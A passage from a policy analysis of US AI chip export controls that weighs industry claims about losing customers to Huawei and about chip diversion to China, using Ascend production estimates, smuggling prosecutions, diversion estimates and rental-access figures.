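Lutnick and Huang were talking mostly about sales to China, where the switch to Chinese suppliers has gone furthest. Chinese companies held 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to Mills, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Huawei's Eric Xu now says that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's there, though ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that Huawei calls data on Nvidia's share hard to collect. If these shares are based on the number of chips or servers, they overstate the Chinese companies' share of computing power, because their chips are less powerful than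 Nvidia's.

Buyers in China switched to Chinese suppliers because of the direct export restrictions and because Beijing wanted them to, so their switch doesn't count as a cost of third-country enforcement. Mills reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so that stock equals about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in all of 2026, by the estimate given below.

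Chinese tenants that lose rented chips abroad and switch to Chinese ones do count as customers sent to Chinese suppliers. Aolani's $2.5 billion installation for ByteDance would hold about 50,000 B200 chips at $50,000 each. Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of 8,000, a fifth of that of a B200 in a large rack. ByteDance would therefore need 250,000 of them to replace the lost computing power. That is more than three-quarters of this year's estimated output of the 950DT, the version with the faster memory, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000.

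ByteDance would therefore probably go without much of that computing power, at least for a year or two. If it buys from Huawei, Nvidia's lost sale is an intended effect of the policy but Huawei's gain is not, so an estimator should record that gain separately. These purchases would also leave fewer Ascend chips for other buyers. The November 2026 rule would therefore make it harder for Huawei to supply a Malaysian bank, because it sends Chinese tenants home.

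The industry's warning about friendly markets is really about non-Chinese buyers in third countries, such as that bank.

### Whether Huawei has chips to export

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. The research group Epoch AI now puts the 2025 figure at 800,000. Part of the gap may come from differences in what they counted, since many of those chips contained processor parts from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Still, the official figure was a poor guide to what Huawei could sell, and today's estimates could be wrong too.

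Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's range.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch estimates that only 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

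The shortage is already affecting Huawei's customers. The company recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and can't meet demand in China, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Stan reports in *HBM smuggling* (2026) that Huawei has also told some clients to find their own HBM.

These quantities are small compared with the trade they would have to replace. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing $80 billion of AI chips this year, equivalent to about 1.6 million B200s or 4 million H100s. Huawei's entire output is about 22 percent of that. If it exported 5 percent of its chips, they would replace about 1 percent of the three countries' imports.

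The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the case against the industry most strongly. It argues that Huawei's output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027. This seems exaggerated, because a hundred times Epoch's 2026 figure would be 88 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year. But Epoch's figures agree with the council's broader point that Chinese supply is far too small to fill the gap. The council also thinks that selling three million H200s to China would help Chinese companies build data centers around the world that compete with American ones. If so, generous sales to China could increase Chinese competition in Malaysia.

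The shortage doesn't rule out exports. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, so it may send some chips to a friendly government while Chinese customers wait. At an assumed price of $20,000 per chip, a $500 million project would need at most 25,000 chips, less than 2 percent of this year's output. Huawei could easily supply a few prestigious government projects, but it couldn't supply Southeast Asia's commercial clouds.

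In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, 14 to 20 times this year's output. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei could have plenty to export. The industry's warning is more plausible for 2030 than for 2027, because a country still waiting for US licenses then would have more choice.

### What the chips and software can do

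The Ascend 950DT does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor.

This difference matters because AI companies use chips both to train models and to run them. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, spread over thousands of chips. When a trained model writes an answer, each chip spends much of its time reading the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. The 950DT is therefore much closer to meeting the needs of a buyer that wants to run a chatbot than those of a buyer that wants to train its own large model.

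Epoch reports that when DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, when most of the company's text generation still ran on Western hardware. In December 2026, however, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

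Software explains part of the difference. Most AI developers use Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei's engineers helped DeepSeek, but a cloud builder in Jakarta could not expect the same help.

But the builder may not need much help if it only wants to run a popular Chinese model. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips, so others can start from a working system. Switching is much harder for a bank that has spent years writing its own CUDA programs.

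The industry is right that more users would improve CANN. Epoch describes how this could happen, with labs pushing the hardware to its limits and finding faults that Huawei then corrects. But the labs best able to do this are in China, and they already have a reason to use Ascend because Nvidia's best chips are hard to get. A few thousand chips in Malaysia would add little to what Huawei learns from DeepSeek's 160,000.

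Huawei's 2026 bid to the Egyptian government covered 2,008 chips, worth about $40 million at $20,000 each. The company spent roughly $25 billion on research and development in 2024, so third-country sales would have to be many times larger to make much difference to that budget.

### Price and electricity

No authoritative price exists for the 950DT, so Epoch assumes $20,000. It assumes about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

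The best public evidence on electricity is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), which covers Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest, though Epoch puts its capacity at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Epoch estimates that Horinger had the computing power of 81,000 H100s and drew 170 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,500 for a rack of B200s, so Horinger's chips need roughly three times as much electricity for the same arithmetic.

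Horinger runs on the older Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch assumes that a building planned for 2028 will hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips and add 135 megawatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. We can compare a 5,000-chip B300 installation with two Ascend replacements by assuming that each B300 uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack. The comparison also assumes an electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 80 percent, and it excludes cooling.

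| | 5,000 B300s | Ascend 950DTs with equal bandwidth | Ascend 950DTs with equal 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5,000 | 10,000 | 33,750 |
| Cost of the chips | $200 million | $200 million | $675 million |
| Power | 10 megawatts | 18 megawatts | 61 megawatts |
| Electricity per year | $7 million | $13 million | $43 million |

Huawei's price isn't close to competitive for work that depends on arithmetic, but it could be for running finished models, where the extra electricity costs only $6 million a year, or $30 million over five years. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost the owner of 5,000 chips $31 million. A long wait for a license could therefore cancel Nvidia's electricity advantage for buyers who run finished models, and they are the best case for the industry's claim.

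The comparison assumes that Huawei delivers promptly, but the company's bid to Egypt allowed 12 months for construction. It also leaves out the costs of moving software, a larger building and extra networking. If Epoch's $20,000 figure does not include the 60 percent price rise, the 950DT now costs $32,000, or $320 million for 10,000.

### The political risk of buying from Huawei

A buyer can't escape US export rules simply by choosing a Chinese chip. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate those rules, because the chip was probably made with American technology. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that no government has yet tested the warning by publicly refusing to comply.

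The risk is greatest for a company that also uses American hardware. A cloud builder with 5,000 Nvidia chips would risk its future supply, and perhaps its bank loans, by adding a few hundred chips from Huawei. A buyer that has already lost access to American chips risks much less. Wrongly refused buyers are therefore more likely to switch than delayed ones, and each probably helps Huawei more.

Governments are also freer than companies to buy from Chinese suppliers. The US government would hesitate to blacklist a ministry in a friendly country, and a government may accept some difficulty to get a system that no foreign power can cut off.

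### Deals announced and systems installed

Huawei has been offering Ascend chips abroad since 2025. The table separates what it or its customers announced from what came of it.

| Date | Buyer or market | Size | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand chips | No completed sale |
| May 2025 | Malaysia, national AI servers | 3,000 chips | Withdrawn within a day |
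| June 2026 | Latin America | Not stated | Huawei was considering it |
| August 2026 | Egypt's government | 2,008 chips | No sale announced |
| September 2026 | Malaysia, national AI project | Chip count unclear; budget of $494 million | Under evaluation, nothing signed |

Announcements of Chinese chip deals need to be counted separately from installations. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would be the first to run Huawei's AI servers at national scale, with 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office retracted the remarks the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. A tally based on the original headlines would have included a loss for Nvidia that never happened.

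Sixteen months later, in September, Malaysia was considering Huawei again. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, and that Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) explains that the government wanted more control over national data. At the time, a Malaysian buyer could still get Nvidia chips without a US license. If Malaysia signs a contract in 2027, the November rule may have helped Huawei win it, but the rule can't have been the original reason for considering Huawei.

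Egypt is the best recent example of direct competition between Chinese and US suppliers. Huawei offered 1,408 of its top 950-series chips for training and 600 more for running models, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the whole offer equals about 270 Nvidia B300s, or fewer than four racks. The State Department began to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

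*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center built on Nvidia technology. That sum would buy only about 25,000 B300s, a quarter of what 200 megawatts could power, so it may cover just the building or a first phase. Egypt chose Nvidia even though Egyptian buyers had needed US licenses for advanced chips under the 2023 rules. The US government's active help may have mattered more than the licensing paperwork, and few private cloud builders in Jakarta can count on such help.

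Lee describes Chinese technology deals in the region as broad but shallow. There have been dozens in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, many of them for surveillance or smart cities, but the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. Elsewhere, Huawei has shown interest in deploying its AI chips but has not announced sales. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, quotes one of its regional executives, which makes Brazil worth watching.

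By late August 2026, Stan could find no confirmed export of an Ascend chip, although the chips had been marketed to foreign customers for more than a year. Some sales may have stayed secret, since buyers and sellers both have reason to avoid Washington's attention, but a large data center is hard to hide.

### Chinese cloud services and models

A customer can also switch to a Chinese supplier without importing chips. Huawei's cloud division began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on November 30, 2026. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. The article gives no customer numbers or chip locations.

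Renting Ascend chips located in China avoids importing them and perhaps some of the political risk. This suits a start-up in Bangkok better than a ministry that wants to keep its data in the country. Because the chips are scarce, Huawei can't serve many foreign tenants without turning away Chinese ones. A rented Ascend counts as substitution only if the customer would otherwise have rented or bought American chips.

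Companies can use Chinese AI models without buying Chinese chips. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data center. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that does so takes business from American AI labs but not from Nvidia. Most companies choose such models because they are cheap and adaptable, and those reasons would remain even if BIS approved every license in a day. Counting all use of Chinese models as a cost of chip enforcement would therefore greatly exaggerate that cost.

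The one indirect link is that a company short of chips may pay DeepSeek to run the model for it, and DeepSeek may run it on Ascends. Nvidia then loses a sale, though probably a small one, and nobody outside DeepSeek could identify it.

### How to measure the switch

For now, Huawei's supply limits how many sales could be lost. If Huawei exported 5 percent of its 2026 output, or 75,000 chips, and all of them were 950DTs running finished models, they could replace 37,500 Nvidia chips. At $50,000 per Nvidia chip, including its share of the server and rack, lost sales would total $1.9 billion, about 2 percent of what Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand import. Those exports would also take nearly a quarter of the year's 950DTs away from Chinese customers. No exports have been confirmed so far, so the actual loss for 2026 is probably much closer to zero.

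Better figures for 2027 would have to come from installed systems, since customs records usually list AI servers together with other computers and are unlikely to help. The most useful data would be the number of Ascend chips running outside China each quarter, by country and owner, and what each refused or delayed buyer did next. BIS could track those buyers by asking sellers to report why a customer withdrew an order and which supplier it chose instead. Chip companies already know of many such cases through their sales teams, and publishing them would support their argument better than issuing another warning.

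A rise in Chinese sales would still not prove that the rule caused it. Suppose the Chinese share of new AI chips rises from 1 to 6 percent in the five listed countries during 2027, but from 1 to 4 percent in similar countries where no license is needed. Three points of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and the rule would account for the other two. In an $80 billion market, those two points are worth $1.6 billion a year.

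Sellers should also record why each buyer left. Losing a customer because its license took 200 days, or because BIS refused the license by mistake, supports the industry's argument. Losing a ministry that wanted a system outside American control does not, because a faster license would not have changed the ministry's decision.

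## Testing the claim that diversion is overstated

The chip industry's second argument is that very few chips reach China illegally, so tighter enforcement burdens lawful buyers for little benefit. If so, enforcement costs a lot for each chip it stops. Suppose a measure costs lawful sellers and buyers $600 million a year and stops 20 percent of diverted chips. If smugglers would otherwise divert 300,000 chips a year, the measure stops 60,000 at a cost of $10,000 each. If they would divert only 3,000, it stops 600 at $1 million each, about twenty times the price of a chip.

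An estimate should use the number of chips that smugglers would divert without the enforcement measure, which nobody can observe directly. The number that go missing today isn't quite the right input, because enforcement may be keeping it low.

### What Nvidia has said

Jensen Huang made the claim most plainly in Taipei on May 17, 2025, four days after BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg News. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) gives two of his reasons: the hardware is too large to smuggle easily, and customers know the rules and monitor themselves. According to Fortune, he told Bloomberg that a Grace Blackwell system, which holds up to 72 chips, weighs nearly two tons. That July, Nvidia added that data centers need service and support, which it provides only for authorized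 products.

The company has since narrowed its position. Shortly before the Computex trade show in 2026, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance. Techstrong IT (2026) calls this a rare admonition of a major partner. Taiwanese prosecutors had just begun the island's first crackdown on illegal AI hardware exports.

By the fall, Nvidia was mainly defending its record with one customer, Megaspeed. Huang said Nvidia had checked that Megaspeed did not illegally send chips to China, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says Ties to Company in Spy Probe* (2026). Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year," according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

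On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after the customer resisted inspections (The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026)). He also said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion of chips sent to Malaysia (Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026)). The two statements are compatible, since a company can drop a customer on suspicion alone. But the second covers only what Nvidia found about chips sent to Malaysia, which is a much smaller claim than that no evidence of diversion exists anywhere.

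Nvidia's failure to find evidence carries less weight because the company has repeatedly said it cannot see diversion once hardware leaves authorized channels (Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Huang's assurances about Megaspeed also need outside support because he had a personal connection to the company. He resigned on November 12 after admitting to affairs, including one with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not a relative. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, the day the US government moved to blacklist Megaspeed (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)).

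### Whether smuggling is as hard as Nvidia suggests

Smugglers can ship a two-ton rack as ordinary freight with false labels, even though it is too big to carry through customs in luggage. A $3.5 million rack is worth about $1,750 per kilogram, so even expensive air freight adds little to its cost. Smugglers can also buy eight-chip servers instead of racks, and each server weighs roughly 140 kilograms and fits in a crate.

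Large systems are easier to account for because an inspector can count racks in a hall, but counting works only if the inspector can tell a real server from a fake one. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up thousands of non-working replicas for the company's auditors in August 2025, and later for US officials. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers from one box to another.

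The lack of support is a disadvantage, but resale prices suggest that Chinese buyers can manage without it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges, and buyers would be unlikely to pay extra for machines they couldn't keep running. A distributor quoted in the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* compared the market to a seafood market with "no shortage".

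Nvidia's argument is stronger for established customers. A cloud company with $2 billion of Nvidia hardware would be foolish to risk its next order for a quick profit on 500 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence’* (2025) reports Huang saying that customers are careful when they sell to third parties. But a shell company founded to buy one batch of servers has no next order to protect, and most of the known cases involve some kind of intermediary.

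### Prosecutions and investigations

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes how a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

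The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the amount smuggled is the total the intermediary bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They believe most of the rest also went there, because the intermediary had nowhere to put so many servers. If the dates are right, more than a thousand servers left for China in the weeks just before Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. He may not have known about them, but if so, a chipmaker's being unaware of diversion is poor evidence that it isn't happening.

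One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his new trial date is March 2027, according to Patel. The third man has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

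The table includes the other large cases and one small one that is typical of many.

| Case | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million specifically alleged to have reached China | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one absent |
| California man | $300 million of servers | Charged in fall 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Guilty plea in 2025 |
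| Three people accused of smuggling through Thailand | Chips worth millions of dollars | Charged in March 2026 |
| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 H100s | Fraud charges pending |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation, no reported charges |

Only the guilty pleas amount to convictions. The Hao Global figure comes from Epoch's summary of a plea deal. Sun's plea shows that the Super Micro scheme existed, but the government still has to prove Liaw's part in it. In the Thailand case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes chips that the defendants "sought", and the attempt may not have moved any. Two smaller US cases from 2025, involving ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, add about 1,600 H100s and 400 older A100s to Epoch's list.

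A Singapore court could convict three men of fraud without deciding whether any chips reached China. The Singapore Police Force (2026) accuses them of falsely telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. That would be fraud against the suppliers wherever the servers went.

Megaspeed matters most to the estimates because it is the second-largest alleged case and the least certain. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully.

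Nobody has yet resolved this in public. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations, but warned her for playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed maintains that American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspectors found no violations.

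The blacklisting doesn't settle the question either. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diversion, but it did not say that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Megaspeed's case also shows that one seller's refusal may achieve little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia cut it off. The hardware presumably came from server makers or resellers. At $50,000 per chip, $787m would buy nearly 16,000 chips.

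### Estimating the chips nobody caught

Adding up the known cases gives only a rough total. Epoch's list comes to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89 percent of that computing power. If Megaspeed can explain where its chips are, the total falls to the equivalent of 171,000 H100s. But the list omits smuggling that went undetected, which would raise the total.

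The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate the total number of smuggled chips since the trade was small. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. For 2024, CNAS (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases, and warned against treating the result as a count of confirmed smuggling.

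Epoch estimated the total in two ways. Its first method starts with the alleged cases, subtracts something for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides by the share of smuggling that someone detects. For example, if 80 percent of the alleged 282,000 H100 equivalents were truly diverted and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 900,000 H100 equivalents

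Epoch's median by this method is lower, at about 530,000, because Epoch also accounts for doubts about individual cases. For instance, it counts only $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers as diverted and allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch considers rates from 10 to 80 percent and bases its median of 25 percent partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than tax evasion, because the goods are large and one arrest can expose years of shipments. The simplified calculation above gives 282,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and almost 2.3 million at 10 percent.

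The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Intermediate values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. This is close to the CNAS figure, but the match is weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed much of the method from CNAS.

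This method depends on brokers' listings and what brokers tell journalists. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Their reporting is good evidence that a market exists but much weaker evidence of its size, because several brokers can advertise the same servers and brokers have reason to exaggerate their stock to attract customers.

Epoch combines the two methods to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

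### The estimates as a share of sales

To compare estimates from different years, we need the number of chips sold in each year. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts total sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. These figures imply sales of about 2.5 million H100 equivalents in 2022 and 2023 combined, roughly 5 million in 2024, and roughly 12.5 million in 2025.

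The table converts the estimates on that basis. The 2025 figure from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, builds on the CNAS estimate for 2024.

| Year and source | Smuggled H100 equivalents, with 90 percent range | Share of chips sold that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, CNAS | Hundreds to low thousands of chips | Below 0.2% |
| 2024, CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 2% (0.3–12%) |
| 2024, Epoch | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 3% (1–8%) |
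| 2025, ChinaTalk | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 2.5% (1.4–4.5%) |
| 2025, Epoch | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 4% (1.5–10%) |

On this scale, the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are fairly close, at 2 to 4 percent. Part of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch's 2024 estimate is 24 percent higher than CNAS's in number of chips but 54 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch assumes more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s.

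Converting dollar figures into chip counts also requires care, because the price of a server covers processors, memory and networking equipment as well as the AI chips. Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers contained about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 per chip, because it assumes that half were older, cheaper models. At $50,000 per chip, a reasonable figure for B200 servers, $2.5 billion would buy only 50,000 chips.

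Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on brokers or indictments. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would cover about 64,000 chips at $50,000 each. It doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently and some of the servers may contain no AI chips. It also leaves out anything that smugglers declared as other goods.

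These estimates give both sides some support. A diversion rate of 4 percent is small for Nvidia, but Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The global rate also understates diversion in the markets that enforcement targets. If three-quarters of the chips sold in 2025 went to the United States, the smuggled chips would equal about 15 percent of those sold elsewhere.

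The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that there is no diversion, but the cost of stopping each chip remains very uncertain. Epoch's range for 2025 is 110,000 to 751,000 diverted chips, so the $600 million measure from the start of this section would cost between $4,000 and $27,000 per chip stopped.

### Chinese access without smuggling

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds rented chips to those inside China, and this total is the better measure of what Chinese labs can use.

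Rental is probably the larger channel for new computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aolani planned to install about 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, equal in computing power to roughly 91,000 H100s. That lease would provide nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch attributes to the Super Micro scheme, and no chip would have to enter China.

No one has a good count of all such leases. The analysis of Chinese cloud rental estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold through 2025 are available to rent worldwide. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies rent, since they share the capacity with everyone else. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing $80 billion of chips in 2026, or about 4 million H100 equivalents. Chinese tenants would need only 12 percent of these to match Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling in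 2025. They probably use more than that, since the industry believes that about half of Malaysia's existing data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries are even harder to count, because a chip that a subsidiary keeps in Singapore never appears in a Shenzhen market or a Chinese customs record. The November blacklisting included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that news reports identify as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and BIS has not said which chips, if any, reached unauthorized users.

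Nvidia could therefore be right that smuggling is small while Chinese companies still use a lot of American computing power. The next table shows what different measures would do, assuming Chinese companies gain 1 million H100 equivalents a year through rental. The smuggling figures are Epoch's 2025 median and a much lower one closer to Nvidia's view.

| Measure | Total access if smuggling is 480,000 | Total access if smuggling is 20,000 |
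|---|---|---|
| None | 1,480,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Location checks that stop half of smuggling | 1,240,000 (16% less) | 1,010,000 (1% less) |
| Tenant licensing that stops 60 percent of rental | 880,000 (41% less) | 420,000 (59% less) |

The amount of smuggling determines whether location checks are worth the burden they impose, but it hardly affects the case for tenant licensing. The two main requirements of the November 2026 rule therefore need different evidence. BIS justified the five-country requirement by the risk of diversion, so if Nvidia is right that diversion is overstated, the case for making a Thai hospital group wait for a license is much weaker. Nvidia's argument has little bearing on whether a German data center with a large Chinese tenant should need a license, because that requirement concerns rental rather than diversion.

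The channels also affect each other. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost a legal source, and the Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months. Tenants who lose rented capacity in February 2027 may also turn to smugglers. If tenant licensing removed 600,000 H100 equivalents of rental and a tenth of that demand shifted to smuggled chips, smuggling would rise from 480,000 to 540,000 H100 equivalents. Licensing would still reduce total access by 36 percent, but inspectors in Malaysia and Singapore would have more smuggled chips to find.

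## Adding up the costs and choosing a cheaper rule

The smuggling estimates give a rough idea of how many chips tighter enforcement could stop. To judge whether a rule is worth having, we also need to know its total cost to lawful companies and how it compares with other ways of stopping the same chips.

### Counting each loss once

The safest method is to start from the affected orders and classify each one only once, as on time, late, or never delivered. A refused order may have waited 135 days before the refusal, but those days are already part of the time the buyer spends without servers, so adding a separate delay cost would count them twice.

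Suppose a Malaysian builder orders 400 chips for $20 million. After months without a license, it cancels, the seller ships the servers to Texas, and the builder eventually buys Huawei chips. A tally would overstate the cost if it included a $20 million lost sale, $1.9 million for the delay, another $20 million for the switch to Huawei, and the fall in the builder's share price. There was only one order, and the American seller found another customer for the servers. The fall in the share price can be used to check the estimate but should not be added to it.

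The table splits the loss by who bears it. It assumes that the builder goes a year without servers, at the earlier figure of $14,000 a day, and that the seller needs a month to find the buyer in Texas.

| Whose loss | What to count | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian builder | A year without servers | $5 million |
| American suppliers | Paperwork and a month of holding stock | $0.15 million |
| Texas buyer | A gain, if it would otherwise have waited a year for chips | Up to −$5 million |
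| The world | The sum of the three | As little as $0.15 million |

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, tells US agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The office reinstated this 2003 version in February 2025 after withdrawing a 2023 update, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An analyst who followed it but left out the effects abroad would find that refusing the Malaysian builder cost almost nothing.

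Hardware also keeps some value when its owner's plans fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that resale listings of Nvidia chips have risen since BIS announced the November rule. An owner who sells $20 million of servers for $16 million loses $4 million, and the buyer can still use them.

### Figures that mislead

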